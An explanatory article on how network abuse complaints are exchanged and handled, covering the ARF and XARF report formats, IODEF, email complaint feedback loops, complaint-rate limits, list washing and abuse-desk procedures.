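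An attacker can also provoke a flood of genuine reports. Some operators run honeypot mailboxes, which no real person uses, and automatically report every message they receive. An attacker who discovers such a mailbox can send it forged messages in bulk and overwhelm some desk with the resulting reports. The Incidents field offers a partial defence, since it lets one report stand for many similar messages. Falk and Kucherawy suggest reporting each of the first ten incidents, then every tenth up to 100, then every hundredth up to 1,000. On that schedule, 1,000 messages would produce 28 reports. However, the desk would see the details of only those 28 messages, and the other 972 may have been different.

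### Hiding the complainant's name

A spam message usually contains its recipient's address, so a report that includes the message can reveal to the spammer who complained. To prevent this, some mailbox providers replaced the name in every recipient's address with "xxxxxxxx". That protected their users, but an abuse desk with 50 such reports couldn't tell whether they came from 50 people or one.

The remedy in *Redaction of Potentially Sensitive Data from Mail Abuse Reports* (Falk and Kucherawy, 2012) is to replace each name with a code that stays the same from one report to the next. In their example, bob@example.net complains about a message headed "Make money fast!", and his provider hides his name in three steps:

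1. It joins a secret key, "potatoes", to his name, which gives "potatoesbob".
2. It runs the result through SHA-1, a function that turns any text into a code of fixed length from which the text is hard to recover.
3. It converts the code into printable characters, which begin "rZ8cqX", and puts them in place of "bob" in the enclosed message.

If Bob complains again, the same characters will appear in the new report, so the desk can tell that one user made both complaints without learning who it is. Someone may be targeting that user.

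This protection is weak, as Falk and Kucherawy admit. The enclosed message still has its Message-ID, and anyone with access to the sending server's logs can use it to find out where the message went, so they don't insist on strong cryptography. A provider could hide the Message-ID too, but an abuse desk needs it to check the complaint against its logs. The message may also name the recipient in its body, and they think it extremely unlikely that any software could recognise every way a message might do this.

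How much a report should hide depends on who will read it. A spammer who learned Bob's address could cause him more trouble. But a list owner with a script like Levine's needs the address to take Bob off the list, and without it would have to search the logs. Falk and Kucherawy assume that a provider has vetted the senders with which it has a standing arrangement. A provider can't vet every abuse desk it might write to.

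Large providers have decided that some kinds of report pose too great a privacy risk. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Failure Reporting* (Jones and Vesely, 2026), a standard from May 2026, covers ARF reports sent to a domain's owner about individual messages that used its domain but failed authentication. A legitimate message may fail the check by accident, so a report can disclose an employee's termination notice or an unannounced product. Jones and Vesely write that many large providers limit these reports or send none, and rely on aggregate statistics instead. This shows that a provider may be unwilling to send whole messages to outsiders, even when they would be useful evidence. It isn't evidence that providers also hold back complaints, because software generates these reports without any complaint from a user.

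### Reports that nobody asked for

Most ARF reports go from one mail system to another under a private agreement, known as a feedback loop. Falk and Kucherawy call these solicited reports. An unsolicited report comes without prior arrangement, perhaps from an organisation the desk has never heard of, and creates significant work for the desk. RFC 6650 therefore sets out several duties for organisations that send them, especially those that send large numbers automatically.

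Falk and Kucherawy advise sending only abuse reports that the recipient can act on. This rules out reports about things that aren't abuse, reports to an address where nobody will act, and reports that are hard to read or use. They also advise against reporting a message merely because a filter flagged it as spam, or reporting all of a sender's mail because some of it was abusive. They consider reports based on user complaints or on mail to honeypot addresses far more likely to be accurate. That seems right for spam, where the abuse desk mainly needs to know that the person who received the message objects to it.

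The text part of a report should also repeat all the information the desk needs, because some desks use ticketing software that can't read the other parts. The sample report above doesn't do this, since its text leaves out the time of arrival. With only the date, the desk couldn't tell which customer had held a shared dial-up address at two in the afternoon.

The sender should be able to receive replies, because a desk may need to ask for more information and is more likely to discard or block reports from an address that doesn't accept mail. This contact can also lead to a regular feedback loop between the two organisations. Reports should also pass DKIM or SPF checks so that the desk can tell who sent them.

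Finally, the sender must give recipients a way to ask it to stop sending reports. This is the only one of these duties that Falk and Kucherawy express as a "must", which in RFCs means an absolute requirement. The others are "shoulds", which a sender may set aside for a good reason. Falk and Kucherawy consider this duty essential because a desk needs a way to keep a flood of reports from damaging its systems. They concede that there is no standard way to make the request, so each desk has to contact the sender by some other means.

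Desks have obligations too, though lighter ones. A desk should not reject a complaint just because it isn't in ARF, so the retired teacher's forwarded message should still get through. MAAWG's members had found little use in replying to complaints that arrive through a feedback loop, but Falk and Kucherawy think an unsolicited report may deserve a reply from a person, saying what the desk did. They argue that replying is in the desk's own interest, because a mailbox provider that hears nothing back may start to filter the network's mail more strictly.

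## How was the report format extended beyond email?

ARF requires the complainant to attach an email, but someone whose server is attacked usually has only a log. In a port scan, for example, an outsider tries a machine's numbered ports in turn to see which services answer, and the victim's only record is a list of connection attempts. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood one target with traffic, leaves a similar record.

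ARF is also awkward for reporting a phishing page, which imitates a real login page to collect passwords. An email may link to the page, but another company may host it. In that case, an ARF report about the email would go to the network that sent the email, which can't take the page down.

ARF's narrow scope was deliberate. In *Format for Feedback Reports*, a draft from a few months before the final standard, Shafranovich (2010) told providers to use the format only for email abuse and related issues.

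### From X-ARF to XARF version 4

A separate format, X-ARF, covers the other kinds of abuse. According to Abusix's *Eleven Ways XARF Format Enhances Reporting Network Abuse*, it came from network operators and national computer emergency teams that needed to exchange many kinds of abuse data in bulk. Abusix, the spam-trap company that later led the work, says X-ARF began as an open community effort.

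pyxarf, an early tool, gives an idea of how X-ARF worked. The user supplied some evidence and a report type, such as "login-attack". The tool checked the report against that type's schema, a file of rules about which fields a report may have and what each may contain. It could also look up the abuse contact and send the report by email, or print it in YAML, a plain-text format for names and values. The tool had its last real release in 2019.

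Version 3 of XARF, as the name is now written, used JSON, a text format that programs in nearly every language can read. When sent by email, a version 3 report kept ARF's three parts but replaced the original message with a JSON file. According to the documentation in XARF's old repository, the designers unofficially added a feedback type, "xarf", to ARF's short list. They expected ordinary ARF software to fail when it reached the new type, and software adapted for XARF to continue and open the JSON file. An operator that already handled ARF therefore still had to do some programming.

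Version 4 is a complete redesign. The project archived the version 3 repository on 16 June 2026 and told new users to start with version 4. The old schemas remain online, so software that depends on them still works, and the new libraries convert version 3 reports automatically.

### A DDoS report, field by field

The documentation for XARF's Python library includes a sample report about a DDoS attack. The version below adapts that sample, using invented organisations and adding an evidence item whose longest values are shortened.

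```
{
  "xarf_version": "4.2.0",
  "report_id": "a1b2c3d4-e5f6-7890-abcd-ef1234567890",
  "category": "connection",
  "type": "ddos",
  "source_identifier": "192.0.2.100",
  "source_port": 1234,
  "first_seen": "2024-01-15T10:00:00Z",
  "timestamp": "2024-01-15T10:30:00Z",
  "destination_ip": "203.0.113.10",
  "protocol": "tcp",
  "reporter": {
    "org": "Example Bank",
    "contact": "security@bank.example",
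    "domain": "bank.example"
  },
  "sender": {
    "org": "Example Security",
    "contact": "reports@security.example",
    "domain": "security.example"
  },
  "evidence_source": "honeypot",
  "confidence": 0.9,
  "evidence": [{
    "content_type": "text/plain",
    "description": "Log of the attack",
    "payload": "MTA6MDA6MDAg...",
    "hash": "sha256:4f1c...",
    "size": 2048
  }]
}
```

Every report must include eight fields: version, report ID, timestamp, reporter, sender, source, category and type. ARF's three required fields don't include the source.

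If this report reaches the network that holds 192.0.2.100, the abuse desk must first find the customer. It may need the source port to do so, but that field is only recommended.

The desk also has to choose the right time. The libraries fill in the timestamp when they create a report, which may be well after the attack. Here the attack began at 10:00 and the report followed at 10:30. If the address was reassigned to another customer in between, a desk that relied on the timestamp would suspend the wrong one. The desk needs the "first_seen" field instead, but the Python library only gives a warning when a DDoS report lacks it.

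The reporter is the organisation with the complaint, and the sender is whoever transmits the report, in this case a security company working for a bank. Each must give a name, a contact and a domain. The clinic with the false bookings could supply all three, but the retired teacher has no organisation and probably no domain. XARF is designed for organisations, so an individual would need someone else to send the report.

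Evidence can be any kind of file, such as a log, a screenshot or an email. The software converts it to text and records its size and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The "evidence_source" field records how the reporter learned of the attack, and "confidence" is the reporter's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the report is to be right.

A log of a DDoS attack is often weaker evidence than a spam message. Some floods don't need replies from the target, as email delivery does, so the attacker can forge someone else's address as the source. The abuse desk should check its own records for matching traffic before it acts.

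### How a recipient checks a report

xarf-rs, a third-party library written in the Rust programming language, includes the official version 4 schemas and follows the same procedure as the project's own libraries:

1. It checks the report against the schemas. A missing compulsory field is an error, and so is a malformed date or email address.
2. It looks for fields that the schemas don't define and issues a warning for each.
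3. If asked, it lists the optional and recommended fields that the report leaves out.

A desk can also choose a strict mode, in which recommended fields become compulsory and unknown fields cause errors. The sample above would fail in strict mode without its source port. Strict mode makes the format harder to extend, because adding a useful new field to a report causes it to be rejected. ARF avoids this problem by requiring software to ignore unknown fields.

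The documentation for XARF's C# library also recommends that desks refuse evidence files over 5 MB each or 15 MB in total, and that they compare each file with its hash.

A report can pass all these checks and still be false, because anyone who invents a log can compute a correct hash for it. Signed reports would at least let the desk confirm who sent them, but signing is only a planned feature of the C# library. For now, a desk that receives XARF by email has to rely on the same sender checks it uses for ARF, such as DKIM.

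### Do 32 types help?

The schemas in xarf-rs define 32 types of report in seven categories:

| Category | Types |
|---|---|
| Messaging | Spam, bulk messaging |
| Connection | Login attack, port scan, DDoS, scraping, SQL injection, vulnerability scan, infected host, reconnaissance |
| Content | Phishing, malware, fraud, child sexual abuse material, child sexual exploitation material, exposed data, brand infringement, suspicious registration, remote compromise |
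| Copyright | General copyright, cyberlocker, link site, peer-to-peer, Usenet, platform for user-generated content |
| Vulnerability | Known software flaw (CVE), misconfiguration, open service |
| Infrastructure | Botnet, compromised server |
| Reputation | Blocklist, threat intelligence |

Falk and Kucherawy warned that a desk might treat all of ARF's few types alike, and it could do the same with XARF's 32. But an XARF type also determines which other fields a report can contain. For example, a DDoS report gives the address under attack, and a phishing report gives the address of the page. That information is useful even to a desk that puts every report in one queue.

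Some types of report also call for a different procedure. Abusix warns that a network without an orderly process for trademark and copyright complaints risks losing its "safe harbor", the legal protection from liability for what its customers do. Networks therefore have good reason to separate copyright notices from reports of port scans.

Precise types may also save time. In the discussion Grobecker started on RIPE's list, Michael Duffy pointed out that attackers move in minutes, while most abuse handling takes hours or days, and by then the attacker has often moved on. If software can recognise a phishing report and find the page's address, a desk that wants to act can do so sooner.

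The disadvantage is that the types overlap. One reporter might classify a probe of a web server as a port scan, another as a vulnerability scan, and a third as reconnaissance. A desk that sorts by type would then file the same incident in three places. A separate type seems worth having if it changes what the report must contain or who should deal with it, and the difference between a vulnerability scan and reconnaissance probably changes neither.

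The project's documentation is inconsistent about the types. The C# library's list includes "phishing_site", "web_hack" and "ip_spoofing", none of which appears in the schemas.

Several types cover automated behaviour, including bulk messaging and scraping (using software to collect data from a website), but none is specifically for AI agents. A report about an agent that did one of these things would fit the existing type, although no core field records whether an agent was involved or which one.

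The clinic's complaint doesn't fit any type well, because the 400 false bookings weren't an attempt to collect data, break in or overload the server. ARF has an "other" type for such cases, but XARF has no equivalent, and xarf-rs rejects any category outside the seven. The clinic would have to choose the least misleading type and explain the rest in the free-text description, which software can't sort reliably.

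### XARF compared with ARF and IODEF

XARF doesn't depend on email. People also send it through web interfaces that connect one program to another, as data streams and over UDP, a basic internet protocol, according to Abusix's *Introduction*. The main differences from ARF are these:

| | ARF | XARF version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Email | Any, including email |
| Evidence | The offending message or its header | Any file, recommended but not compulsory |
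| Compulsory fields | 3 | 8 |
| Types | A handful, mostly unused | 32 |
| Standing | IETF standard since 2010 | Open specification led by Abusix |

The last row matters to an operator deciding which format to support. A new ARF type needs a published specification, whereas XARF's maintainers can add a type as soon as they agree on it. This is quicker but gives operators less assurance that the format will stay the same. For instance, the C# library's older samples, marked version 4.0.0, omit the sender, which version 4.2.0 requires.

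The IETF has a standard that covers other kinds of attack, the Incident Object Description Exchange Format (IODEF). Its current version, RFC 7970, uses XML, an older text format for structured data. *JSON Binding of the Incident Object Description Exchange Format* (Takahashi, Danyliw and Suzuki, 2020), published as RFC 8727, defines a JSON form that can express the same information.

IODEF is for security teams that investigate incidents and share what they learn. It defines almost 60 kinds of object, including the attacker, the wider campaign, changes to the Windows registry and the financial loss. A report can also include a history of what each team has done. Another optional part, the "Expectation", states what the sender wants the recipient to do, which XARF's core fields have no place for.

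A valid IODEF document can be very short. The minimal example from Takahashi and colleagues contains little more than an incident number, a purpose, a time and a contact. It omits the address the attack came from and the kind of attack. Teams that already work together can agree on what else to include, but an abuse desk can't arrange that with the thousands of strangers who send it reports. XARF requires every report to give a source and type, so it suits complaints better, even though IODEF can describe far more.

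### Is XARF the industry standard?

Abusix calls XARF "the industry standard for sharing network abuse reports". Another company, Mindbaz, makes the claim in almost the same words in *Reporting abuse with XARF* (2024), but the page looks like a copy of Abusix's text, so it adds little support.

Abusix's own documentation is good evidence against the claim. The company needs more than 500 parsers, programs that each read one format, to handle the reports its customers receive. It blames the industry's inefficiency mainly on the lack of a common language for reports. If most senders used XARF, one parser could read most reports.

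The same documentation says that several government emergency teams, large internet providers, cloud hosts and universities have adopted XARF, but it names none of them. Abusix's *Leveraging XARF for internal reporting with AbuseHQ* explains how AbuseHQ, the company's product for abuse desks, accepts XARF reports. Any network that uses AbuseHQ can presumably read them, and there could be many such networks, but Abusix is not an independent source.

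A little evidence of interest in XARF comes from outside the company. Grobecker objected to web forms partly because they make XARF reports useless, so the format evidently matters to at least one provider. At least one outside developer found version 4 worth implementing and wrote xarf-rs.

Other senders use their own formats. The *Honeypot ADB Scanner Events Report* from Shadowserver, a non-profit that alerts networks to infected and vulnerable machines, lists machines caught scanning for Android devices. Its "src_ip" and "src_port" fields are called "source_identifier" and "source_port" in XARF, so a desk that receives both formats needs a separate parser for each.

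Download figures are inconclusive. The current C# library had 108 downloads by July 2026, and no other package in the same catalogue depended on it, but that release was a few weeks old. The count also excludes version 3 and libraries in other programming languages.

The policy debates suggest that XARF is still a candidate for a mandatory format. In January 2020, a participant in the RIPE thread *working in new version of 2019-04 (Validation of "abuse-mailbox")* (2020) asked whether the proposal should require XARF. In August 2026, Palet Martínez (2026) suggested that RIPE could "enforce XARF or whatever".

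Nobody independent seems to have counted how many networks send XARF reports or how many can read them, so calling the format an "industry standard" remains a marketing claim.

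## How do complaint feedback loops work?

A complaint feedback loop is a standing arrangement in which a mailbox provider passes its users' spam complaints to the network or sender responsible. If the retired teacher's mailbox provider runs one, she can complain by clicking "report spam" instead of opening a header, looking up an IP address and finding an abuse contact herself.

### From a click to a report

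Falk's recommendations (RFC 6449) divide the work among three parties. The mailbox provider hosts the teacher's email and collects her complaint. A feedback provider turns complaints into reports, and a feedback consumer receives the reports, usually on behalf of whoever sent the message. The mailbox provider is often also the feedback provider.

Suppose the teacher no longer wants a garden centre's newsletter. The garden centre pays an email service provider, a company that sends bulk mail for other businesses, and this company is also the feedback consumer. The teacher's click sets off four steps:

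1. Her mailbox provider records the complaint and may adjust its own spam filter.
2. The feedback provider reads the message's header to find the IP address that delivered the message or the domain that signed it. It then checks who has enrolled to receive complaints about that address or domain.
3. It encloses the message in an ARF report and emails the report to the enrolled contact.
4. The email service provider's software works out which customer and which mailing list the message came from, and takes the teacher off the list.

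The last step can be difficult because the feedback provider may have hidden the teacher's address. Falk suggests that senders put a code in the Message-ID of every email. In one example, "esp-423-27-42460@example.com" stands for customer 423, campaign 27 and recipient 42460. The code means nothing to outsiders, but the sender's software and staff can read it. Falk writes that a very small number of customers often account for the vast majority of an email service provider's reports, and staff quickly learn those customers' numbers.

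The feedback provider passes on every complaint, including the teacher's, without human review and doesn't claim that it is justified. As a result, the loop costs little to run and reports arrive almost as soon as people click. If the complaints continue, the mailbox provider may treat the reports it has already sent as "sufficient notice" to the sender and block the sender's mail.

Mailbox providers expect the sender to stop sending that kind of mail to the person who complained and to fix any underlying problem. They don't expect a reply, and the teacher rarely gets one. If the newsletters stop, she can't tell whether the garden centre took her off its list or her provider's filter is catching them.

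Falk thinks a mailbox provider without a "report spam" button has little chance of running an effective feedback loop. Forwarded complaints are a poor substitute because they often lack the full header and their layouts vary so much that software has trouble reading them.

### How a sender enrols

The reports contain people's mail and often their addresses, so a feedback provider has to know who is requesting the reports. Falk calls enrolment a privilege that the provider can refuse or withdraw at any time.

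When a feedback loop works by IP address, the applicant has to prove that it controls the addresses. It fills in a form, and the feedback provider sends a confirmation message to abuse@ or postmaster@ at the applicant's domain, which the applicant must be able to read to continue. The provider also checks that the public WHOIS records and the names from reverse DNS lookups match the applicant's domain. Software can do part of this, but it often takes some manual work. Falk recommends repeating the checks periodically, since IP addresses change hands and employees leave.

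A loop that works by domain needs a different proof. Validity, which runs loops for many other mailbox providers, describes Yahoo's enrolment process in its guide *Yahoo Feedback Loop* (2024). The applicant publishes a record in its domain's DNS, which only someone who controls the domain can do. Yahoo also sends a code to the address that will receive the reports, and the applicant has to enter it.

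These checks matter because spammers apply for loops on networks that don't belong to them. Falk explains that they want to steal email addresses and other private information. A spammer who managed to enrol for a large company's IP addresses would receive a steady supply of addresses whose owners evidently read their mail. (Fraud also happens in the other direction. Falk warns applicants that an enrolment form that asks for a credit card number is certainly a scam.)

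A spammer can also apply for a loop on its own network and pass the checks, because they only prove that the applicant runs the network. Somebody still has to judge whether the applicant is honest. Falk says a feedback provider may turn down an applicant it suspects of trying to manipulate the figures, for instance by opening fake mailboxes and using them to offset real users' complaints. It may also refuse if it has already decided to block all of the applicant's mail, because reports would then serve no purpose.

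MAAWG, the industry group behind Falk's recommendations, neither endorsed nor condemned feedback providers that start a loop nobody has applied for. The argument for doing so is that some networks don't know they have a spam problem until complaints arrive. But a network may have a rule to close any account after a certain number of complaints. If a new loop suddenly multiplied the complaints, the network might have to disconnect customers who had never been a problem or rewrite its contracts. Falk advises feedback providers who start such a loop to try to contact the network beforehand and to send reports only to the abuse address in its WHOIS record.

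### From AOL's loop to Gmail's totals

AOL ran the first feedback loop, called "scomp", which sent the network a complete copy of each message. Falk wrote in 2011 that loops had existed for more than a decade, which would date AOL's to about 2000 or earlier.

At first, only internet and mailbox providers could receive reports, which they used to find hacked machines and fraudulent accounts or to warn downstream customers. Bulk senders joined later, mainly to learn whether people still wanted their mail. MAAWG published its recommendations for feedback loops in 2010, and the IETF republished them a year later as RFC 6449. They don't represent IETF consensus, but the IESG, which approves the IETF's standards, noted that several MAAWG members had endorsed them and were putting them into practice.

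Many loops still work by IP address. *Feedback Loop Resources*, a list from the same industry group, now called M3AAWG, includes 27 of them, and senders enrol for 23 of these on Validity's website. AOL's loop has since become part of Yahoo's, and Yahoo no longer offers loops by IP address.

Identifying senders by domain has several advantages over identifying them by IP address. A sender in an IP-based loop has to notify each feedback provider whenever it adds or retires a server, whereas its signing domain stays the same. In a domain-based loop, senders that share an IP address can each receive only their own complaints. Domains also help when someone forwards mail from an old account to a new one. The old mailbox provider's server delivers the forwarded message, so an IP-based report would go to that provider, but the DKIM signature can still identify the original sender.

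Yahoo's *Complaint Feedback Loop* covers only mail signed with DKIM. If a hacked machine sends unsigned spam, Yahoo won't send a report, so the network that hosts the machine won't learn about it from the loop. Even when a spammer signs the mail, the report goes to whoever enrolled the signing domain. A domain-based loop is therefore more useful to bulk senders than to the network operators who received the first reports.

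Gmail does not report individual complaints at all. According to Google's *Feedback Loop*, a large sender can add a header called Feedback-ID to its mail, with a code for itself and up to three more for things like the customer or the campaign:

```
Feedback-ID: CampaignIDX:CustomerID2:MailTypeID3:SenderId
```

Google then gives the sender the percentage of mail that users marked as spam under each code, but only if the percentage is unusual and the code appears in enough messages and enough different users' complaints that day. Google tells senders not to use a code unique to one message. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, puts the customer's account number in one of the fields, so it can see which customer is drawing complaints but not who complained.

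M3AAWG lists Microsoft's Junk Mail Reporting Program (JMRP) among the feedback loops that work by IP address, and Microsoft's Smart Network Data Services (SNDS) among those that give only totals.

| | By IP address | By domain | Totals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Microsoft JMRP, Cox, Fastmail | Yahoo, La Poste | Gmail, Microsoft SNDS |
| What the sender receives | The message and usually the complainant's address | The message and usually the complainant's address | Counts or percentages |
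| Can the sender remove the complainant? | Usually | Usually | No |
| Main drawback | The sender must report every change of server | Unsigned mail produces no reports | The sender can't look at the individual complaint |

### A header in place of enrolment

A company that sends mail across many countries may have to enrol with dozens of feedback providers, one at a time. Small mailbox providers may not have the staff to run an enrolment process at all. Benecke (2023), in *Complaint Feedback Loop Address Header*, proposed a way around this. The sender names its complaints address in a header of every message:

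```
CFBL-Address: fbl@example.com; report=arf
```

When a user clicks "report spam", the mailbox provider reads the complaint address from a header in the email and sends an ARF report there. A sender that prefers XARF adds "report=xarf" to that header.

A spammer could put a rival's address in the header so that the rival receives the complaints, so Benecke requires a DKIM signature that covers the header. Suppose the newsletter comes from garden.example but gives a complaints address at mailer.example, the email service provider's domain. Both domains normally have to sign the message, which shows that their owners agreed on who should receive the complaints. If the signatures are missing or wrong, the mailbox provider must not send a report. It must also sign its own reports, and the sender must ignore any report without a valid signature.

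The report must include the Message-ID and, if the sender used one, a code called CFBL-Feedback-ID. The mailbox provider may leave out everything else, including the teacher's address, though the sender can usually still identify her from the Message-ID.

The bigger problem is that spammers can also sign their mail. A manual application lets the feedback provider investigate the applicant, while the header gives it only an address that the signing domain has approved. Mailbox providers can ignore the header, so they could send reports only to senders they already trust, but they would then need another way to decide whom to trust.

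Attackers may be able to forge reports here too, by guessing Message-IDs. Benecke therefore recommends including a code that only someone with the sender's secret key could produce.

Benecke published the header as an experiment that would succeed if one leading mailbox provider and at least two senders used it within two years, by September 2025. In IETF's *Discussion about draft-benecke-cfbl-address-header*, a mailing list thread from before publication, he named 1&1 Mail & Media, the company behind GMX and web.de, as an example of early interest. But no large mailbox provider seems to have announced that it uses the header, and in August 2026 the official catalogue still listed Benecke's document as experimental. He had invited people to report their results in the project's online repository, but Ecosyste.ms' *RFC 9477*, a catalogue entry for that repository, shows no open issues and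 no changes since September 2023.

This is weak evidence, since people could also send their results by email and a company could use the header without saying so. Still, the experiment probably missed its target.

### Complaint rates and limits

Mailbox providers compare senders of different sizes by their complaint rate, the number of complaints divided by the number of messages delivered over the same period. Ten complaints a day could be alarming for a small sender, but Falk considers that number perfectly reasonable for a company that sends 300,000 emails a month, which is about one complaint per 1,000 messages.

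A sender can easily miscalculate the complaint rate, because complaints count toward the day people read their mail, which may not be the day it arrived. A company that sends from Monday to Friday may get a few complaints on Saturday from people catching up, and have hardly any new messages to divide them by. Falk says the rate for such a day can be well above 100%.

A sender can also get its complaint rate wrong by counting the wrong messages. Suppose a sender with a terrible reputation sends 10,000 messages, of which 9,500 go to the spam folder and 500 to the inbox, and ten people complain. The sender divides ten by 10,000 and gets a respectable 0.1%. The mailbox provider probably divides ten by 500 and gets 2%, which Falk thinks is likely to get the sender blocked immediately.

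The provider's method is fairer, because people can hardly complain about messages they don't see. Messages in the spam folder generally don't have a "report spam" button (M3AAWG, 2017), so a sender's complaint rate can fall because the filter has started catching more of its mail. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a help page on the figures Gmail gives to senders, covers the case of a high complaint rate that suddenly drops to zero. The likely cause is that so much of the sender's mail now goes to spam that nobody is left to report it.

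The large mailbox providers have set the following limits:

- **Google:** Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep their rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Gmail counts only mail that reached the inboxes of "engaged" recipients.
- **Yahoo:** Yahoo tells senders to stay below 0.3% and also counts only mail delivered to the inbox.
- **Microsoft:** It is unclear whether Microsoft has a numerical limit. M3AAWG's list gives none for either of its services.

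Google says that delivery suffers when a sender's complaint rate is above 0.1%, and suffers more from 0.3%. A bulk sender above 0.3% also loses access to "mitigation", Google's help with delivery problems, until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. Google counts anyone who sends about 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours as a bulk sender, and a company that does this even once keeps that status permanently. Google began enforcing its sender rules more strictly in November 2025. According to the *Deliverability guides* from Resend, a company that sells email services, Yahoo has no fixed measurement period and may delay mail from a domain with a high complaint rate at any time.

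M3AAWG treats a complaint rate of 0.1% as a sign of serious trouble, but it warns senders not to rely on the percentage alone. A mailbox provider may also look at the raw number of complaints.

### One bad customer among ten

Suppose the garden centre is one of ten customers of a small email service provider, and each customer sends 10,000 messages to Gmail users. For simplicity, assume every message reaches the inbox of an engaged recipient. Nine customers draw three complaints each, and the tenth, which has bought a list of addresses, draws 90.

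| Customer | Messages | Complaints | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 10,000 | 3 | 0.03% |
| The tenth | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| All ten together | 100,000 | 117 | 0.117% |

One customer's complaint rate is three times the upper limit of 0.3%, but an employee who looks only at the total sees a rate slightly above Google's 0.1% and well below 0.3%. That might justify reminding all ten customers about good practice, which would waste the time of nine of them. If the company stops the one customer from sending, the rate for the rest is 27 complaints in 90,000 messages, or 0.03%.

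The garden centre has a reason to want this done, because its mail may suffer if all ten customers send from the same IP address, even though its own rate is excellent. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, the activity of any sender on a shared address affects the reputation of all of them.

To find the tenth customer, the company needs complaint figures for each customer. If a loop sends individual reports, the company can count the customer numbers in the Message-IDs. Gmail doesn't send individual reports, so the company has to put a customer code in the Feedback-ID header before it sends the mail. It also shouldn't use too many codes. If the tenth customer's mail went out under 50 campaign codes and no customer code, each campaign might draw too few complaints for Gmail to show any figures.

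### Mistakes, privacy and list washing

Some people click "report spam" by accident, and some mark their whole mailbox as spam. Others signed up for a newsletter and forgot, or don't trust the unsubscribe link. Falk advises treating nearly every report as a request to unsubscribe, whatever the person meant by it. If the teacher clicked by mistake, she misses a few newsletters and can sign up again.

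It wouldn't be sensible to stop sending every kind of message after a complaint. A customer who reports an email containing his airline tickets probably did so by mistake, and he will be very annoyed if the airline doesn't send the other tickets he ordered, so Falk would ignore that report. In less clear cases, the sender could post a notice on its website saying that it has stopped the emails and asking whether the customer wants them back.

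A mistaken complaint can do more damage if the sender loses an account over it. Benecke gives the example of someone whose friend marks an invitation as spam. He advises companies to consider an account's age and any past suspensions. Unfair complaints also come from people who have lost interest in marketing mail, so Google requires bulk senders to include a one-click unsubscribe option in it.

The second weakness is that reports can expose private data. Feedback providers can hide the complainant's address, and Falk recommends a written agreement that forbids the recipient from passing the data on. Gmail avoids most of the risk by giving only totals, which don't identify who complained. Twilio SendGrid's *Google Feedback Loop (Spam Complaints)* explains that SendGrid, a large email service provider, automatically stops mail to anyone who complains through a traditional loop but can't do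 this for Gmail users. A Gmail user who clicks "report spam" may therefore stay on the list and have to rely on Gmail's filter or the unsubscribe button.

The most serious weakness is list washing, the industry's term for removing the people who complain and continuing to spam everyone else. A loop that identifies complainants gives a spammer the information it needs to do this. The tenth customer could remove its 90 complainants and keep mailing the other 9,910 people, none of whom agreed to receive anything. Its complaint rate would probably fall, since the people most likely to complain would be gone.

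M3AAWG mainly recommends that an email service provider keep a record of each customer's problems. Some customers hope the provider will forget past problems and treat each case separately, while others try to work out the thresholds and stay just below them. A written history makes both tactics easier to spot and helps the abuse desk persuade managers to drop a customer who pays on time. M3AAWG also suggests asking customers where and when they got each address.

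List washing doesn't remove other evidence that a list was badly collected. M3AAWG says a list may have been badly collected if more than 5% of messages bounce because the address doesn't exist, although the first mailing to an honestly collected list can also have a high bounce rate. Bought lists may also contain spam traps, which are addresses nobody uses. Nobody complains from these addresses, so list washing doesn't remove them, and a message to one can put the sender on a blocklist.

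These remedies mostly depend on an email service provider that wants to catch its own bad customers. A spammer who runs their own mail servers can enrol in a loop directly, and then no intermediary keeps a history or asks where the addresses came from. The mailbox provider then has to notice the bounces and spam-trap hits, stop sending the reports and block the mail.

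## How do abuse desks sort and answer complaints?

An abuse desk receives complaints from known senders through feedback loops, in a format that software can read. Everything else arrives in its public mailbox, and much of it is junk. In 2007 a subscriber to NANOG's mailing list guessed that about 98% of the mail in their team's abuse mailbox came from spammers who had harvested or guessed the address. The team still had to spot the occasional real incident quickly. Ramasubramanian (2007), in *Best practices for abuse@ mailbox and network abuse complaint handling?*, replied that a little filtering would deal with the spam. He advised focusing on automation, separate contact points for different problems, and prioritizing whatever was left.

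Two industry documents describe this work in detail. The 2007 *Abuse Desk Common Practices* records what MAAWG's members said at three meetings, starting in October 2006. It reports majorities and fractions without giving the number of respondents, and its editors don't claim the practices are the best ones. It is decent evidence of what experienced staff thought sensible, but not of what most desks did.

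M3AAWG's *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015), written with the i2Coalition, a trade group, is more prescriptive. It acknowledges, though, that not every host will follow all of it. One of the drafters explained on CircleID that abusers had moved from internet providers to hosting companies. In 2016 the two groups planned to expand the document, according to the i2Coalition's *We're Joining M3AAWG*, but no revised edition seems to have appeared.

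### From ticket to closure

M3AAWG blames out-of-date website software for most compromised accounts. Suppose a bakery rents space on a hosting company's server and hasn't updated its website software for years. An intruder uses a flaw in the software to add a fake bank login page. Within an hour, the bank, a security company and two people who received the phishing email have complained to the host.

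Each complaint becomes a ticket with a time stamp. The host's ticketing system should let staff search every open ticket, so they can find the four complaints about the bakery and handle them together. Otherwise, several employees may investigate the same page.

Staff then work out which customer is responsible. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, AWS considers, among other things, which IP address was active at the time of the reported activity. On a shared server like the bakery's, the host runs the operating system and the software, so it can inspect the page itself. If the bakery bought its space from a reseller, who may have bought it from another reseller, the host may have to go through each of them, and each can add a delay.

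M3AAWG sets out six steps for dealing with the customer:

1. Confirm that the complaint is valid.
2. Tell the customer about the problem and how to fix it.
3. Point out which terms or laws the customer may have broken.
4. Give the customer time to fix it.
5. Check that the problem has gone.
6. Close the case and, if necessary, tell the complainant.

The third step protects the host if the customer or the complainant later sues, though it may seem harsh on the bakery, which is also a victim.

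If the bakery doesn't respond, the host should be able to switch off part of its service. It could replace the site with a page asking the owner to get in touch, or temporarily stop a repeat spammer from sending email. A host should terminate the account only if the customer stays silent and the abuse continues. M3AAWG's factors for this decision include the number and type of past violations, how quickly the customer dealt with them, and the size of the account. A large account may have more violations simply because more people use it, which is a better reason for leniency than the extra money it brings in.

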